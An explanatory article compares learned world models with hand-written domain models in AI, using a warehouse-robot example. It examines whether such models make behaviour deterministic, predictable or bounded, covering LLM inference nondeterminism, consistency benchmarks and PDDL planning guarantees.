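# World models and domain models in AI: what the terms mean, and whether learned world models make behaviour deterministic and predictable

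## What "world model" and "domain model" mean

A world model is a model that an AI system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, usually in response to the system's own actions. Engineers today mostly train one as a neural network on data such as video, robot recordings or games. A domain model is an explicit statement, usually written by people, of the objects, relations, actions and rules of one limited subject, such as a warehouse, a hospital's appointment book or a subscription business.

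"World model" comes from psychology and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. "Domain model" comes from automated planning and from software design. The two terms now appear together because people hope that a system with a good model of its surroundings will behave in ways they can foresee and perhaps limit. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of model, and there is no agreed definition. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) found research communities that use "world model" for different things and often work in isolation from each other.

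### The loop between a system and its surroundings

A robot that carries crates between the rooms of a warehouse can serve as an example. Some of the doors between the rooms are locked. The robot's possible *actions* are driving through a door, lifting a crate and putting one down. Each action changes the *state* of the warehouse, which is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next: where the robot is, which room holds each crate, which doors are locked and how much charge the battery has left. The robot receives only *observations*, such as a camera image of a closed door, and a closed door looks the same whether or not it is locked. After each action, the robot uses the new observation to help choose its next action.

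The formal name for this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from the POMDP and uses it to define the other terms. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. For example, the action might be "drive through door 3". If the door is locked, the next state is the same as the present one except that the battery is slightly lower. If it is unlocked, the robot ends up in the next room with probability 0.98, say, and otherwise catches a wheel on the frame and stops in the doorway. A second rule, P(o | s), gives the probability of each observation o in a given state.

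Since the state is hidden, the system has to work with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Suppose one door in five is locked at night, and a sensor that is right nine times in ten reports that door 3 is locked. The chance that door 3 is locked is 0.9 × 0.2 divided by (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, so the robot might still reasonably try the handle.

A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses actions. In Zhu's definition, it takes the task and the history of observations and actions, and returns a probability for each possible action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. "If the door ahead does not open, try the next one on the left" is a policy that involves no explicit prediction. A *planner* is a procedure that uses a model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the model, it would try door 3, then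 door 5, then the loading bay, and discard any route blocked by a locked door before the robot moves.

So a planner needs a transition function, which either a person writes down or a machine estimates from data. Much of the difference between the two vocabularies started with that distinction.

### From Craik's "small-scale model" to trained networks

The idea is older than AI. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it as an account of thought in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided prediction into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into events. He defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. It need not look like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea, but its combined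 oscillations closely followed the water level at a given place. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. He also warned that a working model is an analogy, and so is "bound somewhere to break down".

AI researchers began by building such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a tabletop of blocks, but hand-built models failed to scale to realistic settings. The article also reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s, remarking that "the world is its own best model". The planning program STRIPS (1971) encoded each action as a set of conditions and effects, an encoding that Pang and Sayama (2026),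 in *Business World Model*, describe as a hand-crafted world model. Planning researchers today would call the same encoding a domain model, so the two terms have overlapped for about half a century.

Learned world models appeared around 1990. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, whose world model was meant to "mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world". Dyna takes a real step, learns from it and updates the model with what happened. It then generates imagined steps from the model and learns from them by the same rule. In a 6-by-9 maze, with 100 imagined steps for each real one, Dyna was generally following the shortest route by its fourth trip.

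Sutton also tested two versions of Dyna in a maze that changed. After 1,000 steps, he blocked the short route and opened a longer one. Both versions had models that fitted the old maze well. After the change, one earned almost no further reward, while the other, Dyna-Q, found the longer route after about 800 more steps.

Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* used two networks: a model network that predicted the next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and a controller that learned from errors passed back through the model. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) also used "world model" for a network trained by gradient descent. Schmidhuber allowed for a "perfect model" as well, which a person writes as equations, and that version gave his best results at balancing a pole on a cart. Before learning,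 the pole stayed up for about 25 steps on average, and within a few hundred trials some runs lasted more than 1,000.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularised the term "world model". They recorded 10,000 drives by a randomly steered car in a racing game, then trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image. They then trained a tiny controller, with 867 parameters, to drive using the two networks. It scored 632 on average when given only the compressed image and 906 when also given the predictive network's internal state. For a second game, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then moved it into the real game, an approach that many later papers took up.

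### What people now call a world model

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists at least six kinds of object called "world models", with a lot of overlap between them. Four senses cover most uses of the term that a reader will meet.

The oldest sense of "world model" is a learned transition function. Zidan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning authors often define a world model narrowly, as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a) together with a predictor of reward. For the warehouse robot, this would be a program that takes "crate 12 in room B, door 3 locked, drive through door 3" and returns "still in room B".

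Video generators are the most visible recent addition to what people call world models. They predict what a camera would record next, sometimes in response to a user's commands and sometimes from a text prompt alone. Yu and colleagues think the term's meaning shifted partly because video is plentiful, while recordings with reliable action and reward labels are scarce. But the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) does not count a model as a world model if its only merit is that it generates plausible videos, and Pang and Sayama exclude text-to-video systems such as OpenAI's Sora because these systems do not explicitly support reasoning and planning.

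Other researchers build models that predict latent states, which are learned lists of numbers that a network uses to represent the state. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued most strongly for this approach, on the grounds that a model wastes capacity if it has to reproduce every shadow and texture. A warehouse robot, for example, needs the position of a crate but not the grain of its cardboard. The drawback is that nobody can tell by looking at a latent state whether it represents the crate.

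"World model" can also mean a representation that researchers find inside a trained network. Language models learn to predict text, and some researchers think that in doing so they build an internal representation of what the text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that the evidence fitted a collection of rules of thumb that do not form one consistent map. The dispute is mainly about representations of *state*. A network could accurately represent where every piece is and still have no usable rule for what happens when one of them moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the term in a similarly static sense. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) quotes his definition of world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of the entities in some part of the world.

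Yu and colleagues reduce the dispute over "world model" to two readings. On the broad reading, a world model is anything that predicts or generates future states in any format. On the narrow one, it must take actions as input and support questions about what would happen if the agent chose them. A video generator trained on footage in which robots only ever drove up to unlocked doors will probably show the door opening, because that is what happened in the footage. The clip may look flawless, but it doesn't show whether a particular robot will get through a particular door. The narrow reading is the useful one for questions about behaviour, so "world model" without a qualifier has that meaning from here on.

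### Sorting by output, and an objection

The best-known recent attempt to clarify these terms is *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) from World Labs, the company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. It goes back to the loop of agent, action, state and observation, and sorts systems by which part of the loop they output.

A *renderer* outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. Google's Genie 3, which generates an explorable scene frame by frame, is one. A *simulator* outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can reliably compute on. A *planner* outputs actions. Asked about the room behind door 3, a renderer would return a picture of it, a simulator would return the dimensions and the position of every crate, and a planner would return "turn left". (This use of "planner" is broader than the one above because it includes any system that maps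 observations and goals to actions, whether or not it searches through a model first.) The essay treats simulators as central. It criticises renderers because the buildings in a generated drone shot may look perfect from above but fall apart when somebody tries to drive through the streets below.

In July 2026, the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory responded to the World Labs scheme in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. The team called the scheme the most influential attempt at clarification so far, but objected that it classifies the outputs decoded from a model without defining the model itself. The same internal representation could be decoded into pixels, state vectors or proposed actions, so the type of output does not show what is inside the model or how to build it. The paper defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions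 under limited computing resources. It also adds a second axis to the World Labs scheme, based on whether a system holds its knowledge as predicted observations, latent states, or explicit 3D and object structure.

The objection is fair, but World Labs had already conceded most of it. In its essay, the company describes the three functions as projections of a single understanding and expects them to merge. In September it introduced Atlas, described on its *Research & Insights* page as an "omni" world model, shortly before announcing that it was joining the chipmaker AMD. The Shanghai team also calls the two schemes complementary. The team's one-line definition is rather loose and, taken alone, would arguably include Kelvin's pulleys. Later, the team proposes a better definition, which reserves the term for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how that state changes,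 and make testable predictions.

Both axes matter for predicting what a robot will do. The output determines what an observer can check. An observer can compare a predicted crate position directly with the real one, but a person or another network must first interpret a predicted image. The form of the knowledge inside the model determines whether anyone can find a mistake before it appears in an output, and domain models have always had the better reputation for this.

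### Three meanings of "domain model"

In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, a domain model defines which actions exist, when each is possible and what each changes. For the warehouse, a rule might be that a robot can move from one room to another if an unlocked door joins them, and that afterwards it is in the second room and no longer in the first. The rules don't refer to particular rooms, so the same few work for a warehouse with four rooms or four hundred. A separate file lists the rooms, doors and crates in each problem. A domain model is in effect a transition function written in a form that people can read.

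In software design, by contrast, a domain model is the set of concepts that programmers and people who know the business agree to use in both conversation and code, as described in Eric Evans's book *Domain-Driven Design* (2003). If warehouse staff talk about a "consignment" and a "customs hold", the program has a consignment and a customs hold, and a rule that no consignment under a hold may leave the building. The aim is for staff and programmers to mean the same thing by each word. The model doesn't have to predict anything, although some of its rules restrict what can happen next.

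The third thing the name may refer to is a formal ontology, a logical description of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. For example, it might state that every forklift is a vehicle and that every crate is in exactly one room. A program called a reasoner infers what follows from these statements. Ontologies mostly describe what is true and leave out what an action would do. They can also treat missing facts differently from planning models. If no line in the planning file states that door 4 is unlocked, a classical planner assumes it is locked and plans a route around it. A reasoner for OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, leaves open whether the door is locked. The same list of facts could therefore give engineers different impressions of what the robot may do, depending on which program they use.

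Of these three senses, the planning sense is the closest to a world model, and only a model in that sense gives a planner everything it needs to work out a route.

### How the two terms compare

The typical cases differ in almost every respect that an operator would care about.

| | World model, typical case | Domain model, typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | As wide as the training data: many buildings, objects and lighting conditions | One subject, with a boundary that somebody chose beforehand |
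| Author | A training procedure, working on data that people selected | Engineers and people who know the subject |
| Form | Thousands to billions of numerical weights | Named objects, relations and rules |
| How errors show | A plausible prediction that turns out false | No plan, or a plan that fails at a step somebody can point to |
| Who can inspect it | Specialists, by testing outputs or probing the network | Anyone who learns the notation |

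The row on errors needs a qualification. Suppose the engineer who wrote the planning rules forgot about locks. The planner sends the robot to door 3, the robot stops, and the engineer reads the rule for moving and sees the missing condition within minutes. That is an advantage over retraining a network, which may not fix the error. But nothing warned of the mistake before the robot stopped. A written model gives no more warning than a learned one about whatever its author never thought of, such as a wet floor or a crate left in the doorway.

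These questions are also separate, although the table's columns don't show this. A model can be both learned *and* explicit. Planning researchers have worked for years on programs that recover action rules from records of past behaviour, and *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (2026) continues this work. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses neural methods to recover such rules from records of states that may contain errors, and the rules apply to any number of objects. *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers a world model as executable code, which a person can read and edit. *World Model for Robot Learning* counts models over object relations as symbolic world models.

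A model can be both narrow and opaque. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing model covered a single game and consisted of about 4.8 million weights that no one could read as rules. Broad models can also be written by hand. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, set out to write down common sense one statement at a time.

The word "explicit" can mislead, because papers use it in different senses. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a world model explicit when a learned network gives direct access to its transition function, so that a planner can query it for the next state. An engineer still cannot read such a model to see what rules it follows. *One Life to Learn* uses "explicit" for laws written as symbols.

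Readability is not quite enough either. Worden argues that world models must be symbolic or conventionally engineered for anyone to prove things about them. His example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but we can infer almost nothing from them about the 121st. Worden uses the table as a stand-in for a neural network. But every entry in the table is legible, which suggests a slightly different conclusion from his, that people need a short set of rules covering the untested cases to predict them. A domain model with fifty thousand special exceptions would be explicit but not much help for prediction.

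### A case where the terms overlap

Pang and Sayama's Business World Model, published in June 2026, is both a world model and a domain model. It keeps the loop of states and actions but applies it to a business. The state consists of entities such as subscriptions, with their attributes and relationships. An action changes an attribute that the company controls, such as a price. The dynamics come partly from models trained on past data and partly from rules that people write. All of this is stored in database tables, so adding a new product or kind of action means inserting rows.

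The test case covered 965,991 subscriptions and used a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to estimate each subscriber's chance of cancelling from how often and how widely they use the service, how long they have subscribed, and what they pay. The goal was to cut the cancellation rate among the most frequent 10% of users by at least 0.1 percentage points without losing more than $20,000 in monthly revenue. Language models translated this request into a formal specification. A separate engine without a language model then tried discounts of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, recomputed the predictions for each, and recommended 10%. A 15% discount would also have met both conditions but would have lost more revenue.

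This is a domain model in scope and form, and a software designer who follows Evans would recognise most of the tables. Its function makes it a world model in the narrow sense, since it predicts the next state from a state and an action. Its authorship is mixed, because people defined the entities and the permitted discounts, while a fitting procedure set the weights.

Pang and Sayama stress that the engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. This guarantee covers only the engine's arithmetic, not the language models that turn a manager's sentence into a specification. The system passes the company's business rules to the language model that does the planning, but it does not enforce them. The predicted drop in cancellations rests on the regression, which may only reflect a tendency of people on cheaper plans to stay. The case study reports no trial of the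 discount on actual subscribers, so the engine's answer of "10%" could be wrong even if it is the same every time.

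## What it means for an AI system to be deterministic, predictable or bounded

A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. It is *predictable* to the extent that an observer can say in advance, with a stated accuracy, what it will do. It is *bounded* if it will stay within a named set of behaviours, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

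None of the three properties implies either of the others. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 bits, and the same file always gives the same string. Changing one letter of the file flips about half the bits, and there is no known way to predict which ones without doing the calculation. Someone who has both the function and the file can predict the output by doing the calculation early. An engineer could do the same for a deterministic warehouse robot, given an exact copy of the robot and an exact record of everything it was about to sense. But that record isn't available in advance, and in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, even a nearly exact record is soon of little use.

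A fair die is the opposite case. Nobody can predict the next throw with better than a one-in-six chance of being right, but the average of 10,000 throws will fall between 3.47 and 3.53 about 95% of the time. (The standard deviation of one throw is 1.71, and averaging 10,000 throws divides it by 100.) So whether a random process is predictable depends on what is being predicted. A policy that chooses routes at random may satisfy a manager who wants to know how many crates the robot will move this month, but probably not somebody standing behind door 3, who needs to know which route the robot will take next.

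A robot that wanders at random inside a fence is bounded, though nobody can predict where in the yard it will be at noon. A robot that drives out through the fire exit into the car park at nine every evening is deterministic and easy to predict, but it is not bounded by the walls of the warehouse. Whether a system is bounded, and how useful the bound is, depends on the set chosen. SHA-256 is bounded in that its output is always 256 bits long, but knowing the length doesn't help anyone guess the bits.

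### Where chance can enter

Someone who calls a robot "deterministic" might mean its environment, its model, its computation or its choice of action. The environment is random if, for example, a wheel catches on the door frame in two of every hundred trips, whatever the software does. The model is deterministic if it predicts a single next state rather than a probability for each of several. The computation is deterministic if repeating it produces the same digits. The policy, which chooses the action, is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given situation rather than drawing one at random.

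A model that returns "next room, probability 0.98" every time it gets the same input is deterministic as a computation, although it describes a random event. A robot with a deterministic policy will still get different results from day to day if its wheels sometimes catch.

Good experimenters keep track of what causes variation between runs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) pairs a language model with a separate planning component for tasks in which part of the state is hidden. The planning component is deterministic apart from rounding, so any other variation between runs must come from the language model or from the random numbers that drive the simulated environment. *Belief-State Engine* logs enough data to tell which of these caused each difference.

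### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the *temperature*. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention "temperature zero" means always taking the token with the highest score, which in theory removes all randomness.

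A higher temperature doesn't rule out determinism either. Computers take their "random" numbers from a generator whose sequence is set by a starting number, the *seed*. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software draws the same tokens. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 answers to maths problems at temperature 1. When they fixed the seed and the order of the arithmetic, they reproduced all 512 bit for bit.

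Companies that sell access to AI models do not promise full determinism. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says users can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by fixing the seed. OpenAI also provides a fingerprint code that changes when it reconfigures its systems. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match. Anthropic tells programmers that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero.

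Users can't set the temperature on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models return an error if a request includes a temperature. The same request succeeded when sent through the intermediary OpenRouter, which dropped the setting without telling the user. A researcher could easily publish results "at temperature zero" from a model that never received that setting.

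### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The problem arises because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

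Many language models run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total of exactly 1.

When a language model generates text, it normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and return identical bits each time. It disagrees with the usual explanation for why the order of additions changes from one run to the next, which is that a GPU does thousands of additions at once and its cores finish in an unpredictable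 order. It quotes a version of that explanation from Yuan and colleagues.

The *batch*, the group of users' requests that a server processes together, does vary in size. When there are many requests, the software gives each row of numbers to a single core, which adds it up from start to finish. When there are few, this would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and then adds their partial sums. In the toy example, a busy server would compute (1000 + 4) + 4 and a quiet one 1000 + (4 + 4).

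Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. It returns the same answers when given the same complete set of requests, but a user who repeats a single request may get a different answer, because the answer depends partly on what other users ask at the same moment.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most probable token usually leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model continues from the token it chose, so one changed token can change everything after it. Long answers give this more chances to happen, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes, and models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to rounding.

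### How much changes, and the price of preventing it

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". (Both are correct.)

The company then replaced the relevant *kernels* (small GPU programs that each perform one operation) with *batch-invariant* ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 26 without, though the company had not tried hard to optimise the new kernels. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic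 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on this work.

One prompt about a physicist doesn't show how much this matters, and later measurements are mixed. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school-level maths problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the effect would not have been noticeable from the score alone.

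Yuan and colleagues found much larger variation in small models that reason at length. They tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The variation in accuracy disappeared when they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. That year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers affect the score a lot, but many published comparisons between models are based on differences smaller than 9 points.

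The slowdown from determinism has shrunk, though it depends heavily on the method. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program, take 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the slowdown can affect other users too: when one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic answer, batch-invariant kernels cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, checks it against a fixed-order calculation and goes back if the two differ.

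A mode with "deterministic" in its name may also cover less than a buyer assumes. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch, how the server split up a prompt and its reuse of stored results. Three of the four vLLM and SGLang configurations matched bit for bit throughout with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B.

Qin and colleagues define a deterministic server as one where, for a fixed model and deployment, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce identical scores and tokens up to the length of the shorter output. They built an engine to this definition, with machine-checked proofs, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. They note that an engine could meet the definition and still compute something other than what the model's designers intended.

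Changing the hardware brings the problem back, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and got identical bits from those layers on three generations of Nvidia GPU. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the input changed when their tests ran past midnight, and the resulting differences looked like a hardware problem.

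Many uses of an AI system don't require it to produce identical text each time. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six different versions of one program file over 50 runs, but the property the study checked held equally well in all six, so an operator could have predicted that property without being able to predict the file's exact text.

### Repeating a question and rewording it

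Repeatability applies only when the input is exactly the same, and people rarely word an instruction the same way twice. One supervisor types "take crate 12 to the loading bay" and the next types "crate 12 should go to the bay". A deterministic system might consistently carry out one of these and consistently misinterpret the other.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. At temperature zero, about 24% of outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when it changed slightly. But these figures include any change of wording, even harmless ones.

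Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, counted correct answers instead. Their test, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture. The variants should test the same skill at the same difficulty as the original, though the correct answer may change.

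Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. If a model got c of its six tries right on a question, the probability that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right out of six this is 5/15, so a single wrong answer lowers the question's score from 1 to 1/3. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

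| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question | Four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question lowered their scores by at most about two points, and most of the drop came from the variants.

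Part of that drop comes from multiplying success rates across variants. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were independent from one variant to the next, its 93.8% would become 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, slightly below the actual 80.5%. That small gap means the result on one variant is only weak evidence about the others. An operator who has watched the model handle three versions of a task knows little more about the fourth than the model's general success rate.

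The failures have some pattern. Nearly three-quarters of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and in one family 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. It is therefore easier to predict which kinds of question models are likely to get wrong than which individual questions.

Determinism would probably have raised the score on the strictest measure, because variation between tries lowers that score, but it would not have made a model more likely to get a question right the first time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall on that measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic would leave those wrong. The other half came from questions that a model got right only sometimes, and determinism would make each of these either always right or always wrong.

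These percentages are not everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished collecting questions. They also used each provider's default sampling settings, so the variation between repeats combines deliberate randomness with rounding effects. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they were not asked to repeat them 16 times.

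### Three tests for the evidence

Claims that a world model or a domain model makes behaviour more orderly need to be checked against each property separately.

To test whether the robot gives the *same output twice*, an engineer restores its exact state, replays the recorded observations and compares the results, bit for bit if possible. This is the easiest test to run. A system can pass it with carefully engineered arithmetic alone, even if its model of warehouses is inaccurate.

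The test for *foreseeable output on new inputs* is how well an observer can predict the output beforehand. Before the robot enters a building it has never been in, with a new arrangement of locked doors, the observer writes down which route it will take. The score is how often the observer is right. The observer should also beat a default guess such as "it will take the shortest route", because otherwise a high score may only mean that the building was simple.

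To show that a system is *staying inside a stated set*, somebody first has to state the set, for example "never enters room D while a person is in it". The evidence can then be a count of violations or a proof that there can't be any. After 3,000 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, assuming that future conditions resemble the trials. A proof can give a stronger guarantee, but it holds only as far as the warehouse behaves the way the proof assumes.

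## How a domain model works, and how well machines write one

The rules in a planning domain model still follow the format of STRIPS, which was designed to plan for a robot that would push boxes and navigate. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by a name with parameters, preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action changes). Most planners now read such rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee designed for a 1998 competition so that researchers could test different planners on the same problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) says the language is meant to express only the "physics" of a subject, with no advice about which actions to choose.

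For the warehouse robot, the rule for driving through a door could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?from ?to - room ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?from) (joins ?d ?from ?to) (unlocked ?d))
  :effect       (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from))))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with the names of actual rooms and doors. The robot can drive from one room to another if it is in the first room, the door joins the two rooms and the door is unlocked.

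### A three-step plan

In this kind of planning, a state is a set of facts, and any fact that is not in the set counts as false. Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Then:

next state = (state − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that the state contains everything in pre(a).

This is a transition function that gives a single next state a probability of 1.

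Suppose the robot is in room A with an empty gripper, crate 12 is in room B, and door 3 joins the two rooms. The list of facts does not include "door 3 is unlocked", so the door counts as locked. The goal is for the robot to be holding crate 12. With two further rules, for unlocking and lifting, a planner can find this plan:

| Step | Preconditions | Facts removed | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
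| Unlock door 3 | Robot in A; door 3 joins A and B | None | Door 3 unlocked |
| Drive from A to B through door 3 | Robot in A; door 3 joins A and B; door 3 unlocked | Robot in A | Robot in B |
| Lift crate 12 | Robot in B; crate 12 in B; gripper empty | Crate 12 in B; gripper empty | Robot holding crate 12 |

Facts that a step does not mention carry over unchanged, so the door is still unlocked at the end. This convention was one of the main ideas in STRIPS. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed a separate logical statement for everything an action did not change, such as the positions of all the boxes when only the robot moved. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this difficulty, known as the frame problem, by listing only what each action changes.

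A plan is *valid* if each step's preconditions hold when the step is reached and the goal holds at the end. A validator is a program that checks this by replaying the plan with the update rule, and it shows the engineer which fact is missing when a plan fails. Most researchers use VAL. If the plan is "drive to B, lift crate 12", the validator stops at the first step because "door 3 unlocked" is not in the state. If the plan is "unlock door 3, drive to B", both steps go through, but the validator rejects the plan because the robot ends up holding nothing.

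A valid plan is guaranteed to reach the goal if the starting facts are correct and each rule is true of the warehouse, meaning that whenever the rule's preconditions hold, the action succeeds and changes exactly what the rule lists. Under these conditions, the predicted state after the first step is correct. The validator found that the second step's preconditions hold in that predicted state, so they also hold in the real warehouse, and the prediction after the second step is correct too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the goal holds in the real warehouse after the last one.

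This argument holds however long the plan is and whoever wrote it, even if a language model guessed it. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-written domain models on problems that led to plans of between 2 and 557 steps, and a valid plan with 557 steps has the same guarantee as one with two.

A planner also normally returns the same plan from the same files, though a time limit can change the result. Laule and colleagues stopped their planner after one minute, so a problem that takes 55 seconds on one computer could go unsolved on a slower one.

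### Where the guarantee stops

Both assumptions in the argument are about the warehouse, and no validator can check them. The rule for driving lists three preconditions. But the robot may also fail to get through an unlocked door because the hinge is stuck, a pallet is leaning against the other side or the battery is flat. An engineer could add a precondition for each of these, but the robot could always fail for some other reason. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

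Adding preconditions has a drawback too. Any fact that is not in the state counts as false, so if using door 3 requires "hinge of door 3 is sound", the planner will not use the door until somebody records that fact. With enough preconditions of this kind, the planner would find no plan, and the robot would be safe but unable to do its job.

Rules can also leave out effects. In an example from the PDDL manual, moving a briefcase from home to the office also moves whatever is inside, so the rule needs a clause about the contents. The owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office, but wants the paycheck, which starts out in the briefcase, to stay at home. Without the clause, "paycheck at home" would remain in the state even after the paycheck had moved to the office with the briefcase. The planner would also report that the dictionary can't get to the office, because no rule would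 change its location.

Starting facts go out of date. If a guard relocks door 3 after the robot has unlocked it, the plan is still valid according to the model, but the robot drives into a closed door. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the robot recheck each action's preconditions just before it acts, which is a simple case of enforcing a model's rules at run time. The check needs a sensor for every precondition, and the robot may not have one for a lock.

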